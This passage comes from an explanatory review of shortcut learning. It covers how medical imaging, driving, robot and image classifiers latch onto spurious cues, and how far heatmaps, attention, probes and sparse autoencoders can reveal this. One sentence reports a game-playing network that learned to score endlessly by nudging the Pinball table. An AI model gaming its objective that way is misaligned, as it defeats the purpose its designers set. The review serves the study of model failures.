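In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a detector, again with DenseNet-121. They took 408 positive X-rays from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The detector did well on new images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

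They then edited X-rays to see what the detector responded to. Technicians mark each X-ray to show the patient's left or right side, and the style of these markers differed between the collections. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative one and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. They also swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times, and almost none of these swaps had as large an effect. In another X-ray, moving the patient's shoulders to the top edge multiplied the predicted odds by about 700. Neither change has anything to do with the disease, though these are single examples and the exact factors may not be typical.

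Pictures chosen for publication probably show unusually clear disease, which could have made the Spanish X-rays harder for any detector. To check this, the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but performance still dropped. Simpler models did not close the gap either. More surprisingly, detectors trained on the Spanish data also did badly elsewhere, even though the positive and negative X-rays in that data came from the same region.

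The detectors may still have learned something about the disease. When DeGrave and colleagues trained another network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, it changed the markers but also added cloudiness to the lungs, and the detectors reliably reclassified the altered images. The researchers conclude that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the detectors' performance, though they could not measure that share directly. Some of the performance the detectors kept in Spain might rest on cues that work in both places, such as the patient's sex or the direction from which the X-ray was taken. Testing at a new hospital would not expose shortcuts like these, because they still work there.

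How people assemble an image dataset seems to matter a great deal. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early open dataset from computer scientists, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a systematic review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and shortcut learning was a major reason.

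### Ink and rulers on skin

To avoid comparing different patients, two studies of skin cancer detection showed a network the same moles with and without a suspected cue. Dermatologists often circle a suspicious mole with purple surgical ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested whether this ink affected a convolutional network approved in Europe as a medical device. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas before and after marking the skin.

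The network wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 harmless moles as melanoma without ink and 58 with it. It detected 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with it. The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, so the network still mostly ranked melanomas above harmless moles, but the ink raised many harmless moles' scores above the threshold for flagging melanoma.

When the researchers cropped the marked photographs closely around each mole, false alarms fell to three, compared with 17 for the original unmarked photographs. Removing ink can't explain why the cropped photographs did better than ones that had no ink. Other details of the surrounding skin may have caused false alarms, or the network may have worked better when the mole filled more of the picture.

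In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of the small rulers that some skin cameras add to their pictures. They digitally added six manufacturers' scale bars to photographs of 130 moles and ran them through Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial network trained on more than 150,000 images. Without a scale bar, the network correctly identified 87.9% of the harmless moles as harmless. Four of the six designs reduced this to between 0% and 43.9%, so with the worst one the network flagged every harmless mole. The lowest AUC was 0.520, little better than guessing.

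Because the moles stayed the same, the ink and the scale bars must have caused the errors. It is less certain why the networks had learned to respond to them. The 2019 study suggests that melanomas in the training photographs carried ink more often than harmless moles did, which would make ink a useful cue. In these tests, the shortcut mostly caused false alarms rather than missed cancers, and false alarms can lead to unnecessary surgery.

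### Detecting the treatment instead of the disease

A shortcut that hides illness is more dangerous. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets trapped air escape. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, but the collapse can be subtle. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a DenseNet-121 that other researchers had trained on the NIH collection. A radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the model missed had no drain, then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether a drain was present.

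A system for detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays had an overall AUC of 0.87. Its AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain but 0.77 for those without, who most needed the detector. Drains appeared in 80% of the collapsed-lung X-rays, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whose doctors had already found and treated the problem.

Unlike the ink study, this one compared different patients, so some of the gap may arise because collapsed lungs without drains are harder to see or more often mislabeled. Editing the drains out of the X-rays would show how much the network depended on them.

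The same paper includes a weakness that can occur without a shortcut. A hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994 found 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Researchers use the term "slice" for a subgroup that shares some property, such as subtle fractures or X-rays with a drain. A low score on a slice shows where a model fails, but finding the reason takes a further test.

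Testing at more hospitals might never reveal the problem with drains, because doctors everywhere use them. Zech and colleagues made this point in 2018, warning that a model could perform well at new hospitals and still be of little use in an emergency department. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) reports that failures in medical imaging still concentrate in particular subsets of the data that often don't match the categories hospitals record.

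### Reading genes from tissue slides

Some newer systems try to predict a tumour's genetic features from a microscope image, which could spare patients a slower and more expensive laboratory test. In March 2026, Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues published a study of such systems in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026).

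Genetic features often occur together. For example, mutations in the gene BRAF often occur with microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. A model can therefore predict the mutation by detecting signs of the instability.

Suppose, for example, that 200 of 1,000 tumours have the instability, and 100 of those also have the BRAF mutation. Of the other 800, only 40 have the mutation. A model that predicts the mutation whenever it detects the instability is right for 860 of the 1,000 tumours and has an AUC of 0.80. But it gives the same answer for all 200 tumours with the instability, and the opposite answer for all 800 without it, so it can't distinguish tumours that have the mutation from those that don't within either group.

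Dawood and colleagues tested for this pattern by measuring models' accuracy within groups of patients who shared a related feature, such as tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks. Accuracy often fell substantially within these groups. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* adds that on some tasks the AI systems reached just over 80% accuracy, compared with about 75% for a prediction based on grade alone. Most of the accuracy on those tasks could therefore be achieved using a rating that pathologists already make.

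The fall in accuracy among tumours of the same grade is better evidence that the models used grade than the similar scores are, but neither proves it. Tumours of the same grade resemble one another more, so they may be harder for any method to tell apart. The models may also have learned something about the gene in question even though their accuracy fell.

A shortcut based on a correlated sign may be good enough for deciding which samples to send for laboratory testing first. It is much riskier for choosing a drug, because the errors concentrate in patients whose tumours don't follow the usual pattern. The researchers recommend continuing to use molecular tests for treatment decisions.

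### What a trial with patients adds

All the medical studies so far compared software's output on images with a known diagnosis. A trial that follows new patients can instead test whether using the software improves care.

The largest encouraging result comes from a randomised trial of breast screening in about 106,000 women in Sweden. Gommers and colleagues reported it in *The Lancet* in January 2026, under the title *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without AI, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

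Random assignment makes the two groups of women similar on average, so the difference in detection can be attributed to how their scans were read. The trial also tested radiologists and software together. A radiologist may catch the software's mistakes or trust it too much, and testing the software alone on stored scans can't show either effect. Follow-up revealed cancers that screening had missed. A stored collection labelled from the original reports may count those scans as healthy.

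The trial does not show which features the software relied on. A shortcut that works throughout Swedish screening would have raised the software's score but might fail with other scanners or patients. An average over 106,000 women can also hide a subgroup in which the software did badly. Researchers still need experiments like the one with ink to find such weaknesses.

Trials of this kind are also possible in dermatology, where ink and rulers have misled networks. According to HCPLive, dermatologists in a 2023 prospective study of melanoma screening made significantly better diagnoses when they worked with a commercially approved network. A network with serious weaknesses can still help doctors who know how to photograph a mole for it.

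### Cars that did not react

A driving system combines sensors, trained networks and hand-written rules. When a car hits someone or breaks a traffic law, a learned shortcut is only one possible cause, and official investigators have often pointed to others.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in a 2019 report that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

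The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait a second before reacting to such an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. The board concluded that the probable cause of the crash was that the safety driver was looking at a phone instead of the road. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures.

Of the four stages at which information can get lost, the failure came when the system used what it had already taken in and encoded about Herzberg's presence. The unstable classifications might reflect a gap in the training data, such as too few examples of people pushing bicycles at night, but that is a guess. The discarded positions, the missing provision for jaywalkers and the one-second delay were design decisions.

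The Cruise collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 also involved a person whom the sensors had picked up. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but struck her. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. In its recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Cruise stated that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over.

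Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise's lawyers, found that a side camera had captured the woman's legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Its mistake about the type of crash was enough to trigger the manoeuvre, so the dragging can be explained without assuming that the networks had learned to recognise only upright, whole people.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a system that a human driver must supervise, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of them killed a pedestrian. The agency set out to examine whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond to it. Tesla's system relies on cameras, and glare can wipe out part of a camera image before any network processes it. Retraining the network could not recover an object lost this way, but the software could still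 learn to recognise that its view was poor and slow down.

NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo in October 2025, after one of the company's driverless cars in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo recalled its software that December. The car had stopped before driving around the bus, which suggests that the system had detected the bus or something near it. It may then have misread the signals, or followed a rule for passing stationary vehicles that made no proper exception for school buses. Telling these explanations apart would take more than video from outside the car, such as recordings of what the software computed at each moment.

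### Robots that learned the camera angle

Researchers can study robots more directly because they can choose the training data and see which mistakes follow. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) begin *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* with a test of three robot policies in a simulator. They told the policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task all three had been trained on, but the policies kept picking up a can of Coke instead.

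All three had learned from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded robot episodes from many laboratories. The spoon task came from one laboratory's recordings and the Coke task from another's. Each laboratory tends to film a few tasks in one or two rooms from fixed camera positions. Xing and colleagues found that, as a result, the recordings within each part of the collection look much alike and the parts hardly overlap. The background or camera angle can therefore indicate which part a scene belongs to, and so which tasks are likely.

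They worked out how strong this link is for two equally large datasets that share no camera positions and no tasks. Let C be the sum of four entropies, measured in bits: the uncertainty about the task and about the camera position within each dataset. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other), the link between camera position and task is

4 / (C + 4)

If each dataset has one camera position and one task, C is 0 and the link is 1, so a policy can work without using the instruction at all. With four equally common positions and four equally common tasks in each dataset, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8, and the link falls to 1/3.

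But this kind of variety only weakens the link. However many camera positions there are, the position still identifies which dataset a scene comes from, which is a full bit of information. That information decreases only if the datasets share something. Suppose half of the recordings in each one-camera dataset now show a third task, the same in both. The camera position then gives only half a bit of information about the task, and the link falls from 1 to 0.4. More importantly, each camera position now appears with two tasks, so the policy needs the instruction to choose between them.

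Xing and colleagues tried this on a real robot arm with π0, a policy already trained on large robot datasets. They trained it further on one object filmed from camera position A and another filmed from position B, then asked for each object from the other position. In one example, the policy ignored the instruction and carried out the task usually paired with the camera position, much like the earlier policies that followed the scene layout. The table shows two remedies. The shortcut score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how often people judged the robot to have followed the camera position.

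| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate with swapped positions |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera position each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Third object added, filmed from both positions | 0 | 0.75 |
| Artificial views of each scene from the other position | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Adding the third object also added new demonstrations, so some of the improvement might come from having more data. That is less likely to be the full explanation, because the artificial views only showed existing robot movements from the other side and still raised the success rate from 0.2 to 0.55.

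Simulations with three policies (π0, the smaller MiniVLA, and Diffusion Policy, which takes no instructions) supported the same account. Varying the camera position more within each dataset, or reducing the distance between the datasets, made the policies rely less on the shortcut. The policies usually stopped relying on camera position before they learned to do the right task, so a policy that no longer uses the shortcut can still fail.

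Variety helped only if it broke the link between camera position and task. When the researchers increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position, MiniVLA's success rate in the swapped tests dropped to zero. A laboratory that films each task from a new angle could make the same mistake without noticing.

These experiments used a few objects and camera positions, and the researchers did not test their remedies on all of Open X-Embodiment. They also did not identify which details led the three original policies to the Coke can. The background, the type of robot arm and the camera angle all differed between the two laboratories, and any of them could have been the cue.

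## Can heatmaps and internal probes show what a model relies on?

When a model follows an unintended cue, as the robot policies did, researchers often try to identify the cue with an attribution map, a heatmap that scores each part of an input by its estimated influence on the output. They also examine the network's internal activity. Either method can give convincing but wrong results, so researchers have had to test the methods as well as the models.

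### How heatmaps are made

The simplest map uses gradients. For each pixel, software calculates how much the score for a label would change if the pixel changed by a tiny amount. If S is the score and x the pixel values, the map is

∂S/∂x

For the linear model S = 3x₁ + x₂, the gradient map is 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, whatever the image. In a deep network, the gradient varies from image to image and describes only the effect of tiny changes. Slightly brightening the cable on the warehouse floor may have a different effect from removing it.

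Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a coarser map for convolutional networks. It starts from the last convolutional layer, which still keeps track of position. This layer produces a set of grids, called feature maps, and each one records how strongly a learned feature occurs at each position. For feature map Aₖ, the method averages the gradient of the label's score over all Z positions:

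αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the feature maps, using these averages as weights, and sets negative totals to zero:

map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j))

Suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. Where their values are 4 and 1, the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Where their values are 1 and 5, the total is −0.5, which the heatmap shows as 0 because it sets negative totals to 0. In the VGG network, the heatmap is a 14 by 14 grid, which is fine enough to separate a cat from a dog in the same photograph but not to show which detail of the cat mattered.

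Occlusion needs no gradients. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes sliding a grey square over an image and recording the probability of the correct label at each position. A sharp fall means the square has covered something important. Because the network has to process the image again for every position, occlusion requires more computation than Grad-CAM, typically at least ten times as much according to Selvaraju and colleagues.

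### When two cues cover for each other

Occlusion can miss a cue if another cue is enough on its own. Suppose a model's score for "horse" starts at −4 and rises by 8 if the model detects a horse and by another 8 if it detects a photographer's tag. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−score)), turns the score into a probability.

| Visible in the image | Score | Probability of "horse" | Fall in probability |
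|---|---|---|---|
| Horse and tag | 12 | 0.99999 | – |
| Horse, with the tag covered | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Tag, with the horse covered | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Neither | −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 |

An occlusion map gives both cues a score of only 0.018, although the model uses both. The gradient of the probability is also close to zero, because the probability barely changes with the input when it is near 1.

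Measuring the score instead of the probability solves the problem here, since covering either cue lowers the score by 8. It wouldn't help if the model counted only the stronger cue, because the score would be 4 with one cue or both. Another method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients as the image fades in from a blank one. In the table's example, it gives each cue half the credit, about 0.49.

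Newer methods look for sets of regions. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for regions that together change the predicted label when removed. The search adds one region at a time and also favors regions that support the label when shown alone. This helps in the example, where removing the tag alone has hardly more effect than removing a piece of sky. The tag alone gives "horse" a probability of 0.982 and the sky alone gives it 0.018, so the search would pick out the tag or the horse first and then the other.

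### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

The best-known success of heatmaps involved a real tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses well in standard tests.

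The researchers made their heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's final score and divides it among the units that contributed to it, layer by layer, back to the pixels. If a unit has 10 points to pass back and its two inputs contributed 6 and 2, they receive 7.5 and 2.5 points. The pixel scores add up to the final score.

The heatmap highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but for the Fisher vector classifier it highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" decision but hardly affected the neural network. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence that the classifier relied on the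 tag than the heatmap, which the researchers used to decide what to edit.

People cannot inspect thousands of heatmaps closely, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy, a method that shrinks the maps and groups similar ones. It sorted the horse maps into four groups: a horse with a rider, a tag in an upright photograph, a tag in a wide photograph, and hurdles or other riding equipment. The researchers already knew from single maps that the classifier used the tag, but SpRAy showed how this strategy fitted among its others.

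SpRAy also helped the researchers find a shortcut they had missed when they inspected the neural network's heatmaps by hand. The network needed square inputs, so software filled in the borders of photographs that weren't square. In aeroplane photographs, the filled borders were mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat them as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output. A person still had to identify the cue by working out what the heatmaps in a group had in common.

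What a heatmap leaves out is sometimes informative. In maps of a network that played the video game Pinball, the flippers faded as training went on. The researchers watched the games and found that the network hardly needed the flippers, because it had learned to score endlessly by nudging the table.

### Maps that survive a scrambled network

A heatmap can look right just because it outlines the object in the picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a simple edge detector, which has learned nothing, produces images much like some heatmaps. They proposed two tests. The first replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. The second trains a network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change in both tests.

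When researchers randomised a model's weights, plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely did. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients at each ReLU unit as it traces back to the pixels. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by a Grad-CAM map, and Selvaraju and colleagues had offered it as a way to get sharp detail for a single label.

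Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. After the researchers randomised several blocks of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, people could still make out the bird in the method's heatmap. But the heatmap's correlation with the original was about zero when the comparison distinguished evidence for the label from evidence against it. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the bird's shape can come from the photograph, regardless of what the network has learned.

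*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the 2018 result on Guided Backpropagation. If a picture contains one object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to its edges. The researchers therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined each network's label, and its maps looked different for a random network. The 2018 result therefore depends partly on the pictures, and a method that fails the original test may still be useful for some tasks.

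Passing the weight test is only a minimum requirement, because a heatmap can change whenever the weights change and still highlight the wrong region. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to HiT, a vision transformer designed to be interpretable patch by patch, and found that its maps changed greatly. The paper takes this as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions, but the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

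### Finding a shortcut nobody suspects

The people who found the copyright tag did so without looking for it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether this kind of discovery is reliable. Using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, they added a text tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one category. To check whether a network used the planted cue, they added it to images from other categories. They classed a network as a shortcut model if more than 85% of those images switched to the cue's category, and as a clean model if fewer than 10% did.

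When an image contained the tag, heatmaps usually highlighted it for the shortcut models and often for the clean models too. For the dog photographs, the researchers compared plain gradient maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The shortcut model's maps scored 0.71 and the clean model's scored 0.76, so a highlighted tag was not evidence that the network relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

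The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
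|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Heatmaps lowered the shortcut model's rating by a point, to 3, which is the middle of the scale. Only participants who had both a warning and concept scores clearly rejected the model.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, questioned the similarity scores. In a simulation, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the ideal map, so a high score may mean little. They proposed training a classifier to tell whether a heatmap came from a shortcut model or a clean one. They trained 100 models of each kind on pictures of simple shapes and kept 30 of each for testing. The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the planted cue, compared with 50% for guessing.

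For images of the cue's category that didn't contain the cue, the classifier was still right 84% to 90% of the time, often because it used differences that people could not see. Heatmaps therefore contain more information than people get from them. However, the classifier had learned from 70 shortcut models with the same planted cue, and someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is can't assemble such a collection.

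### Do attention weights explain a decision?

A heatmap of attention weights is easy to make because a transformer already computes them, but the heatmap leaves out the values that the weights multiply. A patch with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the weighted average, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 adds 0.5.

The main dispute began with text models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and then use attention to combine the results. They compared each word's attention weight with the gradient for that word. Average agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across tasks, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. It was higher, from 0.48 to 0.84, for simpler models that processed each word separately.

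The researchers also looked for different attention weights that would give the same prediction. In one negative film review, the model's attention was on the word "waste". They moved it to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative. They argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept that attention agrees poorly with gradients but reject Jain and Wallace's argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, bypassing the part of the network that normally computes them, so their result doesn't show that a trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention may provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

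They then trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention weights. To test whether the new weights were as informative as the originals, they gave each set to a simple model that processed each word separately. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new weights. The original weights had evidently captured something about which words matter. But on patients' anaemia records, the new weights did just as well as the originals (0.932 against 0.931).

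The two sides partly disagree about what an explanation is for. Someone checking for blind spots wants to know whether changing part of the input would change the output, and attention weights don't show this. A vision transformer also has many layers and heads, so a single set of attention weights describes even less of its computation than it does in these text models.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a language model told not to produce a particular word. In the cases where the model was most strongly inclined to produce the forbidden word, its attention to that word in the instruction averaged 0.011 when it produced the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. Its attention to "Do not" was 0.006 either way. The paper calls attention a routing signal, meaning it shows where information could flow but not whether the model uses it.

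### Probes, concept vectors and sparse autoencoders

A heatmap shows which part of an image a model may be responding to, but not which feature of that part. If it highlights a horse's back, the model could be responding to the outline, the colour or the saddle. Researchers look for the feature itself in the numbers that pass between the model's layers.

To train a probe, they run labelled images through a network whose weights stay fixed, and record the list of numbers h at one layer. A linear probe then learns weights w and a constant b so that the sign of

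w·h + b

predicts a fact about the image, such as whether a cable is present. They test it on new images. Recent studies of vision-language models relied heavily on probes, which recovered the colours of dense grids that the full models could not copy.

A linear probe can miss information that a network's activations contain. For example, if two activations differ when a cable is present and match when it isn't, no weighted sum of them can show whether the cable is there, which is the XOR problem. A larger, nonlinear probe could read this pattern, but it might be computing something that the network's own later layers never compute.

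A concept vector connects a feature to the model's output. In the best-known version, TCAV, researchers collect images that contain a concept, such as stripes, and others that don't. They train a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their activity at one layer, and take the direction v that points from the images without stripes towards those with them. They then calculate

∇S·v

where ∇S is the gradient of a label's score with respect to the activity at that layer. If the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the result is 0.4, so making the activity slightly more "striped" raises the score. The TCAV score for a label is the share of its images with a positive result.

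In Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 tests, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes and was less prone to false alarms than heatmaps, but it struggled with the blurred background. It requires someone to name the concept and collect examples of it. When the researchers tested only concepts other than the shortcut, the results did not distinguish shortcut models from clean ones.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a concept in advance. It is a small network that rewrites h as a much longer list z, in which nearly all the numbers are zero, and then reconstructs h from it. Training minimises

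‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

where ĥ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises using many entries of z at once, with λ setting the balance. If training works well, each entry responds to something recognisable. Researchers look at the images that activate an entry most strongly and describe what they share, so they might come across a copyright tag without having suspected one. Their description can be wrong, however, and a feature that the reconstruction leaves out won't appear in the list at all.

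### From present to used

A successful probe shows that a layer contains some information, but the model may not use it. Suppose the last layer before a network's score contains the values h₁ and h₂. The score is S = 3h₁, and h₂ is 1 whenever the image contains a cable. A probe that reads h₂ detects every cable, yet changing h₂ never changes the score. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder can find a feature that the model doesn't use.

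Some methods for repairing a model assume that it has learned both the intended feature and the shortcut but relies too much on the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that theory does not yet justify this assumption. A probe can check whether a particular model encodes the intended feature, but finding out what the model relies on requires an intervention.

One such intervention swaps internal states, as in the ostrich experiment. Researchers could run the model on a photograph with the cable and on a copy without it, then transfer part of the activity from one run into the other. If the model's output changes, the transferred part carries information that affects it.

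The direction of the swap matters when a network has redundant cues. Suppose two parts of the network each register the cable, and the verdict is "not clear" if either does. Removing the cable's trace from one part doesn't change the verdict, because the other part still carries it, but adding the trace to one part in the run without the cable does. Researchers who try only the first swap would wrongly conclude that the part plays no role. Swaps can also create combinations of activity that no real image would produce, so a changed verdict may be weak evidence of how the network normally works.

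### Several shortcuts in one dataset

A model may use different shortcuts for different images, and an average over the whole dataset can hide them. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, developed a way to separate them. It compares heatmaps from three networks of the same design:

- the model under examination
- a reference model trained for the same task on data in which the suspected shortcut is roughly balanced
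- a model trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as a person's gender

For each image, the method divides the three heatmaps into grid cells and ranks the cells. It then measures how closely the examined model's ranking matches the attribute model's after removing what the reference model's ranking can explain. If the examined and attribute rankings have a correlation of 0.7, and their correlations with the reference ranking are 0.6 and 0.5, the remaining correlation is

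(0.7 − 0.6 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.5²)) ≈ 0.58

The cells that contribute most to this figure form the shortcut map. A similar calculation, with the reference and attribute models swapped, produces a map of the cells that support the intended task. Software then sorts the pairs of maps into recurring patterns, which the researchers call shortcut groups. There were eight groups in the main experiments.

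The tests used ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 models on five image collections, with training data deliberately biased to encourage a shortcut. When the task was to identify hair colour in celebrity photographs, the task maps centred on the hair and the shortcut maps on the lower part of the picture. When the task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and the suspected shortcut was the patient's sex, the task maps highlighted the lungs and the shortcut maps highlighted the breast shadow or other areas outside the lungs.

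The groups also helped to find errors. The researchers measured each group's error rate on half of the test images, then used those rates to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% of images contained between 31.5% and 73.8% of the errors, depending on the collection and model, compared with 20% for a random selection. This doesn't confirm that the shortcut maps mark the right places, because the researchers found about as many errors, between 33.9% and 79.7%, when they built the groups from cells that counted against a match.

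Covering parts of the image was a more direct test, and it showed that the task maps had located something the model needed. On images of birds pasted onto land or water, covering the eighth of the image that ranked highest in the task maps lowered the ResNet's accuracy by 26.5 percentage points. Covering random areas lowered it by 8.7 points, and covering the shortcut areas raised it by 1.3.

The evidence for the shortcut maps is weaker. Covering an area that contains a shortcut the model relies on should narrow the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups. With the group maps, the gap narrowed in only three of the ten combinations of collection and model. Some shortcuts, such as the staining of a tissue slide, may be spread across the whole image, and covering part of an image also makes it unusual.

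Achara and colleagues then weakened the activity inside the models in shortcut areas and strengthened it in task areas. This narrowed the average gap in all ten combinations, by between 0.1 and 12.8 points. Weakening activity at shuffled locations mostly had little effect or widened the gap, which suggests location matters. But the shuffled version didn't strengthen any activity, so the two results are not directly comparable.

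A tester still has to name the suspected attribute, and the method handles only one attribute at a time. A tester who already suspects gender can see from a table of error rates that a model does badly on blond men. The maps also suggest where in the image the problem may be, which the tester can then check by editing that part.

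## How can testers find blind spots they did not anticipate?

A tester who already suspects a cue, such as a copyright tag or a patient's sex, can edit it out or compare error rates with and without it. Heatmaps have sometimes exposed a cue that nobody suspected, but they don't do so reliably. Otherwise the tester must rely mostly on the overall score, which can be good despite a serious failure.

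### What an average hides

Suppose a model labels 95% of 10,000 test images correctly, and 2% of the images form a slice, such as photographs taken in fog. If the model gets only 20% of the foggy images right, its accuracy on the rest is

(0.95 − 0.02 × 0.20) / 0.98 ≈ 96.5%

The model makes 160 of its 500 errors on the 200 foggy images, but the fog lowers its overall score by only 1.5 percentage points. Chest X-ray software has had this problem. The review *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* cites research in which algorithms systematically underdiagnosed patients from under-served groups, and notes that such a bias can stay hidden when overall performance meets the standard.

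Rarer cases may not appear in the test at all. If a type of input occurs with probability p, the chance of meeting it at least once in n random inputs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a type of input occurs with probability p, testers need about 3/p randomly sampled inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a type that occurs once in 10,000 inputs, that is about 30,000 inputs.

Testers usually need more than one example to discover a blind spot. If a rare type of input appears once in every 10,000 inputs, a model with a 5% error rate makes about 1,500 errors on 30,000 inputs, and on average no more than three of them involve that type. Measuring accuracy on the rare type to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 examples, which requires about a million inputs. This calculation assumes that the inputs are independent, but a million video frames from one car contain far fewer than a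 million independent scenes.

### Images that a model cannot tell apart

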